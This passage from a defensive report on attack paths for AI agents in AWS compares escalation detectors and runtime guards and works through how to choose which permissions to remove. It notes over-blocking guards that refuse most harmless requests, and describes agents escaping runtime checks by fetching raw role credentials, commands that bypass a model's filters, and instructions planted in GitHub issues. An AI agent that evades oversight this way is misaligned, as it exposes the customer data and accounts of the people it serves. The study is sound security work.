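| Function code and environment variables | What a caller can make a function do, and any credentials in its settings |
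| Programs, accounts and permissions inside Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines | Who can take over a program that has an AWS role |
| Staff access assigned through IAM Identity Center, AWS's central login service | Which employees can work in which accounts |
| Templates and parameters for CloudFormation, which creates resources from written descriptions | What a deployment will create, and any secrets in its inputs |

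Datadog Security Labs says that anyone with permission to list an account's functions will often find credentials in the functions' environment variables, which are missing from AWSHound's graph. An agent with that apparently harmless permission could obtain a key, and the graph would have no edge showing that step.

At its release in August 2026, AWSHound also had no collector for Bedrock, the AWS service that includes AgentCore. SpecterOps says Bedrock is a priority, as are AWS's services for storing container images, running containers and building software. The graph still contains an agent's execution role, because the IAM collector gathers every role, so a forward search from that role works. But it has no node for the agent's runtime or for a code interpreter, so a backward search from the role would miss someone who can use it by invoking a custom interpreter.

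Other gaps vary from run to run. When AWSHound sweeps a whole organisation, it logs and skips any account it can't enter. It also collects at most 1,000 objects from each storage bucket. If it skips the production account, a report of no paths to production is little evidence that none exist, so anyone relying on the report also needs the collection log.

### How many known paths the tools find

In December 2025, the open-source tools all missed the same 27 of the 65 escalation paths in Datadog's catalogue, or 42%. Datadog Security Labs attributes the gaps to unmaintained tools and to tool authors who haven't seen the latest research. Some of the missed paths are small variations on documented ones. For example, researchers had documented how to pass a role to a CloudFormation stack, but not the similar route through a stack set, which deploys the same resources to several accounts. In a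 2021 test by Seth Art, the catalogue's author, each of four tools found between 14 and 22 of 31 paths.

Datadog's announcement didn't include scores for each tool, so haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) set out to provide them. Its author created 57 paths in a fresh AWS account and ran five scanners on it. The author also wrote one of the scanners, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the paths from its catalogue. The other 32 came from a test collection by the security firm Bishop Fox.

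| Scanner | All 57 paths | cloud-audit's 25 | Bishop Fox's 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 (93%) | 25 | 28 (88%) |
| Prowler | 37 (65%) | 6 | 31 (97%) |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 (35%) | 0 | 20 (63%) |
| PMapper | 19 (33%) | 5 | 14 (44%) |
| CloudFox | 4 (7%) | 3 | 1 (3%) |

The author discloses the conflict of interest prominently, and the last column is the fairer comparison. Prowler leads in that column and missed only one path, a chain of three roles. PMapper found that chain, although it has had no release since January 2022. CloudFox's low score is not very informative, because CloudFox is a reconnaissance tool that lists resources for a person to examine.

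A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a better result. In two of Bishop Fox's tests, a principal can change a role's permissions but has no permission to assume the role. Prowler reports these cases and cloud-audit doesn't. The benchmark counts them as misses for cloud-audit, although the escalation would fail unless the principal had another way to use the role. Cloud-audit's other two misses started from an administrator, a case it ignores because an administrator has no further privileges to gain.

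The scoring can also be wrong. The author scored each scanner by matching names in its output, which at first credited CloudFox with 36 paths instead of four. Smaller errors may remain, according to haitmg.pl.

For the example shop, the individual results are more useful than the totals. Three of the five scanners detected permission to replace a function's code (fact a1). Only cloud-audit flagged permission to read a stored parameter, which would let A get token S if the shop kept it in Parameter Store. None of the 57 paths starts in an outside code repository, so the benchmark doesn't test the shop's route through its pipeline.

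#### TAC's results

TAC, the detector by Hu and Khurshid, applies its 219 templates repeatedly instead of matching a list of complete attacks. If a service holds a permission that opens a flow of authority from a role, TAC treats the service as having all of the role's permissions. Those permissions may open further flows, so TAC continues until nothing changes, as the forward search does.

TAC first appeared in 2023, but the results below come from a version from March 2026 or later. They are the share of escalations that each detector missed. Pacu is an open-source attack tool that includes an escalation scanner.

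| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 generated accounts | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 public test cases | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real accounts from a startup | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A language model generated the 500 accounts using published attack techniques, and the researchers checked each escalation by hand. TAC's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it covers documented kinds of escalation, but not that it would find an undocumented one. Both real accounts had paths of at least five steps. The researchers say the other tools failed on them because none can follow a long chain that combines several kinds of escalation, though two accounts are a small sample.

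PMapper's results also show how much the testing method matters. It found 22 of the 31 public cases in TAC's evaluation but only 14 of 32 in haitmg.pl's, although both evaluations drew on the same Bishop Fox collection. That gap is larger than the one between PMapper and Cloudsplaining in either evaluation.

A second version of TAC works with incomplete information. The account's owner hides some entities and declines to answer some of TAC's questions about permissions. With at most ten questions, TAC missed 57% of the escalations in the 500 accounts. With 100 questions, it missed 27%, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. The owner's answers were simulated, so a real owner who hides the most sensitive roles could make the results worse.

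None of these studies measures false paths. Every account in TAC's generated set contains an escalation, so no detector was tested on a safe account. The evaluation gives every detector perfect precision, on the grounds that each reports a path only when the given configuration satisfies every step. But if that configuration leaves out an organisation policy, a detector could report a path that AWS would block.

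### Finding new paths and testing known ones

Any coverage percentage depends on which paths people know about. In *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*, Art (2026) reports finding "over a dozen" new paths with the help of language models. The usual figure of 17 comes from Conference Intel's AI-written review of Art's talk (2026), which has the same title. A scanner that doesn't recognise the new paths now covers a smaller share of the known ones, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

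Language models also suggested attacks that don't work, so Art ran each candidate through an automated test and published only those that succeeded. Without the test, the workflow would have added false paths to the catalogue that others use to judge their tools.

The tests run on Pathfinding Labs, which began as Datadog's own check on its catalogue. It now offers more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments, some with paths that take several steps or cross several accounts. Datadog Security Labs suggests using them to evaluate tools, since the correct answer for each environment is known. In one, only one role has direct permission to read a bucket, but three other principals can reach that role through a chain, so a tool that names only the role misses three of the four principals with access.

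Datadog warns users never to deploy these environments in an account that holds customer data or is connected to production. It recommends a dedicated test account, ideally in a separate AWS organisation, with billing alerts. Checking a reported path calls for the same caution. If the shop tested fact a1 by replacing F's code, it could break the nightly sales report. Copying the relevant roles and policies into a test account with invented customer records would be safer.

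A test account can also show whether a tool reports false paths. The shop could remove R1's permission to decrypt (fact r2) from the copy and run the tool again. If the tool still reports data loss through R1, it isn't checking that prerequisite. Published comparisons would be much more informative if they paired each vulnerable environment with one in which a single missing fact makes the attack fail.

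### When the agent changes the graph

An agent may change an account minutes after a tool has collected data about it. It could create a function, find an access key in a support ticket, or receive a new tool from its developer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the gradual accumulation of access "capability creep" and notes that checks on individual calls can't detect it, because every call is authorised. This leads to the objection that a graph drawn before the agent starts work can't show what access the agent will gain.

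The objection is only partly right. Write cl(K) for the closure of K, meaning everything a forward search can conclude from the facts and positions in K. If x is already in cl(K), then

cl(K ∪ {x}) = cl(K)

The agent gains no further reach by obtaining something the search already counted as obtainable. If A could create functions and assign R1 to them, the search would report that A can control R1 before any such function existed. This is worst-case modelling. AWSHound's composite edge for creating and assuming an administrator role is an example, since the role doesn't exist when AWSHound adds the edge.

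Worst-case modelling doesn't help if the agent can reach something outside the closure, the set of everything the analysis counts as reachable. For example, an access key that a customer pasted into a support ticket might open a different company's account, and no policy in the shop's account would reveal that. If the analyst assumed that the agent already had every tool its developers might add, every agent would look as powerful as its developers, and the analysis couldn't distinguish a narrowly scoped agent from a broad one.

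Two agents can also combine their access. Suppose R1 can copy the shop's encrypted records, only R2 can decrypt them, and R2 can no longer replace F's code. If one agent may change F and another may read token S, they can get readable records only by working together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves more generally that two sets of capabilities can each be safe separately but unsafe together. When agents can message each other, the analysis therefore needs to search for paths from their combined access as well as from each agent's own.

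Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that require several tools and found a step with combined prerequisites in 42.6%. These were benchmark tasks, not attacks on cloud accounts, so the figure shows that such steps are common in agents' work but not how often they are dangerous. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method.

#### Collecting the data again

Repeated collection can find a newly added tool if a collector covers the platform where the developer added it, but an intruder may act before the results are ready. SpecterOps's run over more than 500 accounts took about 15 minutes to process, on top of collection time, while the intruder Sysdig studied had an administrator's key after eight minutes. Repeated collection also wouldn't find the access key in the support ticket, because AWSHound doesn't read tickets or the values of secrets.

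A snapshot can also miss privileges that an identity holds only some of the time. If a deployment role has administrator rights for one hour a day, a snapshot taken at a random time has a one in 24 chance of recording them. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, proposes judging a machine identity by the highest privilege it reaches as it cycles through different permissions. Recurring cycles appeared across 18 observation periods in a large Azure environment. This evidence comes from one organisation, but it shows that the problem occurs in practice.

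An analyst could apply the same idea by keeping edges from earlier snapshots. The combined graph may then join an edge that existed only on Monday to one that existed only on Tuesday. Such a path works if an attacker can keep the access gained on Monday until Tuesday, for example by creating a long-lived key, and otherwise it is false.

In *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds*, Lagonsin (2026) reports the security company Skyhawk's claim that an AI-driven test went from a low-level role to control of a financial company's whole AWS organisation. According to Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds*, a static attack graph of the same environment had shown no viable route, but the AI system found one by manipulating roles as it went. Skyhawk was describing its own product and an unnamed client, so outsiders could not verify this. Even if the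 account is accurate, a forward search with rules for changing roles might have found the route, so the graph may have failed because of its rules rather than because it was based on a snapshot.

#### Checking while the agent works

Several recent systems update a graph as the agent acts and check it before allowing the next step. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) focus on what the agent acquires. The same permitted request to create a virtual machine could return one with a narrow role or one with a much broader identity. Their system withholds a new machine or credential until it establishes what the resource can do, then releases it only if the agent's combined authority would stay within a set limit.

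In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The sequences were prepared in advance, so the result shows that the system applies its rules correctly, but not how it would perform with an agent in a working account. The system also needs detailed evidence from the provider. Zhu and Wang audited 32 items from five outside sources and found that none alone supplied all the evidence it needed.

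*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's task into structured constraints, and a program builds a permission graph from them. The graph grows as the agent works. For example, if the agent reads a secret, FAVA labels anything that depends on it as secret, and a solver blocks any attempt to send that data to a forbidden destination.

FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5% of 801 cases, but that figure makes it look better than it is because most cases called for a refusal. In the two largest test sets, it allowed only 1 of 16 and 2 of 56 harmless cases, respectively. A guard that refused everything would have scored 92.6% on the first set, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and would have matched its 84.4% on the second. FAVA made no mistakes on the remaining 225 cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it blocks ambiguous requests by design, but an agent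 is of little use if it can't do its ordinary work.

Two other papers model different parts of the problem, but neither approach would show what a newly found cloud credential gives access to. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) tracks which permissions a user's latest instructions still support, so if the user changes a travel date, the agent loses permission to book the old one. *ATAG* (2025) adds rules about AI agents to MulVAL, including one for how an attack on one agent can spread to the next.

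Runtime checks also work only if the agent can't bypass them. Zhu and Wang require that the agent never receive the raw credentials, and FAVA requires every action with an effect to pass through its gateway. An agent in AgentCore can violate both requirements, since any code in its virtual machine can fetch the execution role's credentials and call AWS directly.

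## Choosing which permissions to remove

Unlike a runtime guard, removing a permission from the account works no matter which program sends the request. Choosing what to remove is hard for the shop because every permission in its table has a business reason.

A cut is a set of facts whose removal closes every known path to an outcome. Every attack needs all the facts in at least one minimal set, so a cut has to include at least one fact from each set. The agent has three:

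direct data loss: {a1, f1, f2, r1, r2, e1}

data loss through the pipeline: {a2, s1, g1, g2, d2, f1, f2, r1, r2, e1}

unauthorised deployment: {a2, s1, g1, g2, d1}

Removing a1 alone leaves the pipeline route to the customer records open. Removing any one of the five facts that both data-loss sets share (f1, f2, r1, r2 and e1) stops data loss but not deployment. Removing a single fact cannot stop both outcomes, because the six-fact and five-fact sets share no facts.

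Removing two facts is enough, one from the six-fact set and one from the five-fact set. This works for 29 of the 30 possible pairs. The exception is a1 with d1. Removing d1 stops R2 from replacing the production service, but R2 can still replace F's code, so the ten-fact set remains intact.

The contractors' own access to the token narrows the choice further. Six of the 29 pairs include a2, the agent's permission to read the token, and removing a2 doesn't affect the contractors' access. Removing any of the other 23 pairs prevents both outcomes for the contractors as well as for the agent.

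### What each removal would cost

| Fact | What the shop loses by removing it |
|---|---|
| a1 | The agent's ability to update F without review |
| f1 | The nightly report (running F by hand would reopen the path) |
| f2 | The report (giving F another role with the same access would reopen the path) |
| r1 or r2 | The report, because F can't read the records |
| e1 | F's outside connections, which the report may not need |
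| a2 | The agent's ability to push its work |
| s1 | The ability of anyone to push with the token |
| g1 | Automatic tests on branches that nobody has reviewed yet |
| g2 | All releases through the pipeline, or only those from other branches if the shop keeps its trust in the main branch |
| d1 | Automatic releases of the production service |

Most pairs stop the report, the agent's work or the releases. The affordable ones combine a1 or e1 with g1 or g2.

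The shop would find it hard to confirm that it had removed e1, even though removing it looks easy. F has to reach the storage service to read C, and strangers can have buckets on the same service, so blocking the rest of the internet would not be enough. The path would also reopen if somebody later let the agent invoke F and read its reply. Removing a1 avoids both problems.

Of the two pipeline facts, g1 is more useful to the developers because it lets them test a change before asking for a review. The shop can keep g1 and narrow g2 so that the production role, R2, trusts only jobs on the reviewed main branch. Tests on other branches would still run, but without access to that role.

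Under this arrangement, the agent can still write a change to F and push it to a branch. A reviewer then merges the change, and the pipeline uses R2 to update F. The agent loses only the ability to change F immediately. Releases from the main branch continue as before.

Narrowing g2 works only if the main branch's review rule also works. Whoever holds the token must not be able to approve their own change or turn the rule off. Jobs on unreviewed branches must also be unable to write files that a main-branch job later runs, which Cline's triage job was able to do.

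### Running the search again

The shop should rerun the forward search from A after each proposed change.

| Change | What the search adds to control of A | Outcomes still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| None | All seven conclusions, in four rounds | Both |
| Remove a1 | All seven conclusions, in six rounds | Both |
| Narrow g2 | Possession of S, control of F and R1, plaintext of C, data loss | Data loss |
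| Remove a1 and d1 | Possession of S, control of R2, F and R1, plaintext of C, data loss | Data loss |
| Remove a1 and narrow g2 | Possession of S | Neither |

Once a1 is removed and g2 is narrowed, the agent gains the token in the first round of the search and nothing in the second. It can still push code, but only reviewed code runs as R2.

The shop should also add the new arrangement to its rules. An approved change can still reach F and send customer records out, so the path stays in the analysis, with the reviewer's approval as a prerequisite. The shop also has to add any permission the agent gains, such as one to propose merges, to the graph before the rerun.

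### Finding the smallest cut

In a plain graph, the smallest number of edges whose removal separates a start from a target equals the largest number of routes between them that share no edges. Programs use this fact, the max-flow min-cut theorem, to find a minimum cut in polynomial time. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019), which describes a security measure for industrial control systems, explains that this method doesn't carry over easily to AND/OR graphs, where finding the minimum-weight cut is NP-complete.

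Counting attacks that share no facts can underestimate the size of the smallest cut. Suppose three attacks need the facts {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}. Any two of them share a fact, so the count is one. But removing any one fact leaves one attack intact, so the smallest cut has two facts.

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, studies a different kind of graph, in which each node is a state of the whole network and the same attack technique can label many edges. It proves that finding the fewest techniques to disable is as hard as the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection. Choosing the shop's cut is a small case of that problem. Checking a proposed cut is much easier, and in the paper's graphs it takes time proportional to the graph's size.

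Because finding the smallest cut is hard, Jha and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly removes the fact that appears in the most remaining sets. The shop has five sets, including the contractors' two. Facts s1, g1 and g2 each appear in four of them. Removing any of these three facts leaves only the six-fact set, so a second removal completes the cut.

The greedy result is never more than H(d) times the size of the smallest cut, where

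H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

and d is the largest number of sets that any one fact belongs to. For the shop, d is 4 and H(d) is about 2.08. If one fact belonged to a million sets, the limit would be about 14.4. That is a weak guarantee, but the method often does better, as it does here.

Counting sets ignores disruption, so the greedy method ranks s1 equal to g2, even though removing s1 would stop the agent from pushing anything. If somebody scores the disruption each removal would cause, a program can choose the fact that breaks the most sets per unit of disruption. It should also account for changes that remove several facts together, such as an organisation-wide policy that might take the permission to replace functions' code away from 300 agents.

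Some companies can't remove enough permissions to block every attack path. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) studies how to defend a Windows network when only a fixed number of edges can be blocked. A version of this problem is NP-hard even in plain graphs, but the paper presents faster methods that use the particular structure of Windows networks.

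### Heat-ray

In *Heat-ray*, Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) describe an early system for choosing removals in a very large graph. The graph had about 350,000 nodes and 4.5 million edges, and used data from one organisation's Windows network over eight and a half days in March 2007. An intruder who controlled a computer could act as anyone logged in to it, take over other computers where those people were administrators, and continue from there.

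The organisation had no single target to protect, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be a disaster. Heat-ray therefore looks for a sparse cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. It also needs a weight for each edge, measuring how undesirable its removal would be, and nobody could set millions of weights by hand. In each round, Heat-ray proposes 900 edges or groups of edges to remove, an administrator accepts some and rejects others, and a learning program uses the answers to estimate the remaining weights.

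Before any changes, 981 of 1,000 sampled computers gave an intruder a route to more than 1,000 others. After one round of changes, 453 did, and after ten, 41 did, a 96% reduction. The first round took administrator rights from nine overly large groups and secured 69 automated scripts. Over the ten rounds, 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals were acceptable, and the exercise took less than three hours. A combination of simple rules, such as restricting where the most powerful accounts could log in, left more than 240 dangerous computers.

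Dunagan and colleagues judged which proposals were acceptable using guidelines they had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators. They then calculated the 96% reduction from the graph, so it is what the organisation could achieve by making every accepted change, each of which would still take someone's time. Heat-ray's graph also has no edges that require several conditions together, so its method would need adapting for rules like the shop's.

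Vendors make similar claims with less evidence. In *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, Kohler (2026), the chief product officer of SpecterOps, says that BloodHound Enterprise identifies a focused set of relationships whose removal can eliminate many attack paths at once. The announcement gives no figure for how many paths a typical fix closes.

Even an accurate count of the paths closed could mislead. In the earlier example of ten roles that can all assume one another, removing the edge from the starting role to one of the eight roles in between closes 13,700 of the 109,601 paths, but the starting role can still assume the target directly. A much better measure is Heat-ray's, which is the number of starting points from which serious harm is still possible.

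### Matching the remedy to the edge

A company should first remove permissions that nothing uses, since doing so has almost no downside. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. A minority with very broad wildcards probably accounts for much of that excess, because more than half the applications had no excess permissions. Still, 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that could help an intruder gain more privileges.

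Permissions that somebody uses need a remedy suited to the edge.

| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate role for each agent | Access that an agent has only because it shares a role | Paths from each agent's own permissions, and paths that agents can complete together |
| A permissions boundary or organisation-wide denial | The named action, even if another policy allows it, within the limits of that policy type | Approved exceptions, and other actions with the same effect |
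| A sandbox with no execution role | The edge from code in the sandbox to a cloud role | Credentials and data that someone passes into the sandbox |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen copy after it expires | Immediate misuse, and misuse by anyone who can renew |
| Access limited to the invoking user's | A user's route to data that only the agent could read | Misuse of the user's own access by a third party |
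| Human approval | The step, unless a person agrees | Mistaken approvals, and any route around the approval |

#### Roles, denials and sandboxes

In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, applications with a separate policy for each function had 3.6 times the permissions they needed, while applications where all functions shared one policy had 95.94 times. The same reasoning supports AWS's advice, which Unit 42 repeats, to replace AgentCore's default role with a custom one for each production agent.

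But separate roles don't amount to a cut. Suppose the shop split its agent into two, one that can replace F's code and one that can read the token. The first could no longer cause an unauthorised deployment by itself, but the second could still cause both outcomes through the pipeline.

An organisation-wide denial suits a powerful permission that few principals need. BeyondTrust gives the example of InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, an AgentCore permission that lets its holder run commands with full control of an agent's virtual machine, where the execution role's credentials are available. These commands bypass the model, so its safety training and filters can't block them. Any policy that allows all AgentCore actions grants this permission. BeyondTrust recommends denying it across the organisation except to an approved list of principals.

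Such a denial doesn't stop someone from assigning a powerful role to a new agent and running code through that agent another way, so BeyondTrust also advises companies to check who may pass each role that AgentCore can assume. It recommends leaving out the execution role for code interpreters and browsers that don't need AWS access. AWS requires an execution role for the runtime that hosts an agent, so that role should have as few permissions as possible.

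#### Short-lived credentials

A shorter credential lifetime would have helped METR, whose intruder used a stolen key for three weeks. It helps much less against an agent that can renew its credentials. For example, code that stays in an AgentCore virtual machine can collect a new set when the old one expires.

In the Heat-ray paper, Dunagan and colleagues tested what would happen if a login's stored credentials disappeared immediately after the login. In the median case, an intruder starting from one computer could still reach more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, because new people kept logging in. An attack graph should therefore keep the edge for a short-lived credential and mark it with a time limit.

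#### The user's access and the user's approval

Limiting an agent to its user's access still gives it more access than most tasks need. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that uses a developer's broad GitHub token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. An attacker who planted an instruction in one of those issues could exploit the rest of the assistant's access.

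Requiring human approval can cover that gap if people read what they approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't establish carelessness, but it does suggest that a routine prompt alone is weak protection for a path. Parkinson and colleagues propose combining related requests into one question and basing its explanation on facts recorded by the system that issues credentials, because the agent's own explanation could come from an attacker who planted an instruction.

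### Whether the agent is still useful

One objection to tight scoping is that it removes the reason for having an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges that agents are valuable because they can choose how to do a task, and that this tempts developers to give them broad access from the start. A company can work out which permissions a fixed function needs by reading its code, but the permissions an agent needs change with each request. The paper argues that anyone evaluating a restriction should count the legitimate requests it refuses and the work it creates for users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

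One approach is to set an agent's permissions for each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this, with explicit reauthorisation when an agent needs to exceed those permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a version of this approach on tasks from a fictional company. A small language model read each task description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task required.

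Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access an agent would have had with every permission. Adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 21 of the 100 test tasks then lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% also includes those wrongly removed permissions. Fixed bans on certain combinations of permissions, used without the predictions, did worse. In three departments, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks.

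These results support the objection for agents that do unpredictable work, although an invented company can't show how often real tasks would fail. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement that nobody has yet tested. An agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time from a budget. The price rises as its session gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out:

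price multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

A session with one of the three costs 1.5 times the basic price, and a session with two costs three times. The system never allows a session all three. Earlier access still counts after the agent gives it up, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues concede that this limit would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception.

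A budget would not be enough for permissions that can cause irreversible harm. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can take seconds, so they would forbid such access or require approval for each use. A budget also depends on recognising everything an agent can cause. If R1's access were not treated as within the agent's reach, the agent could plant code in F, and the customer records that F later reads would not count against the budget.

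The objection is weak for the shop's agent, because the agent can do its maintenance through reviewed changes. Review would take someone's time and delay changes to F. If the agent had to repair F within minutes in the middle of the night, that delay might be too long. The shop could then keep a1 and remove e1 instead, while still narrowing g2, but it would have to make sure that F had no other way to send the records out.
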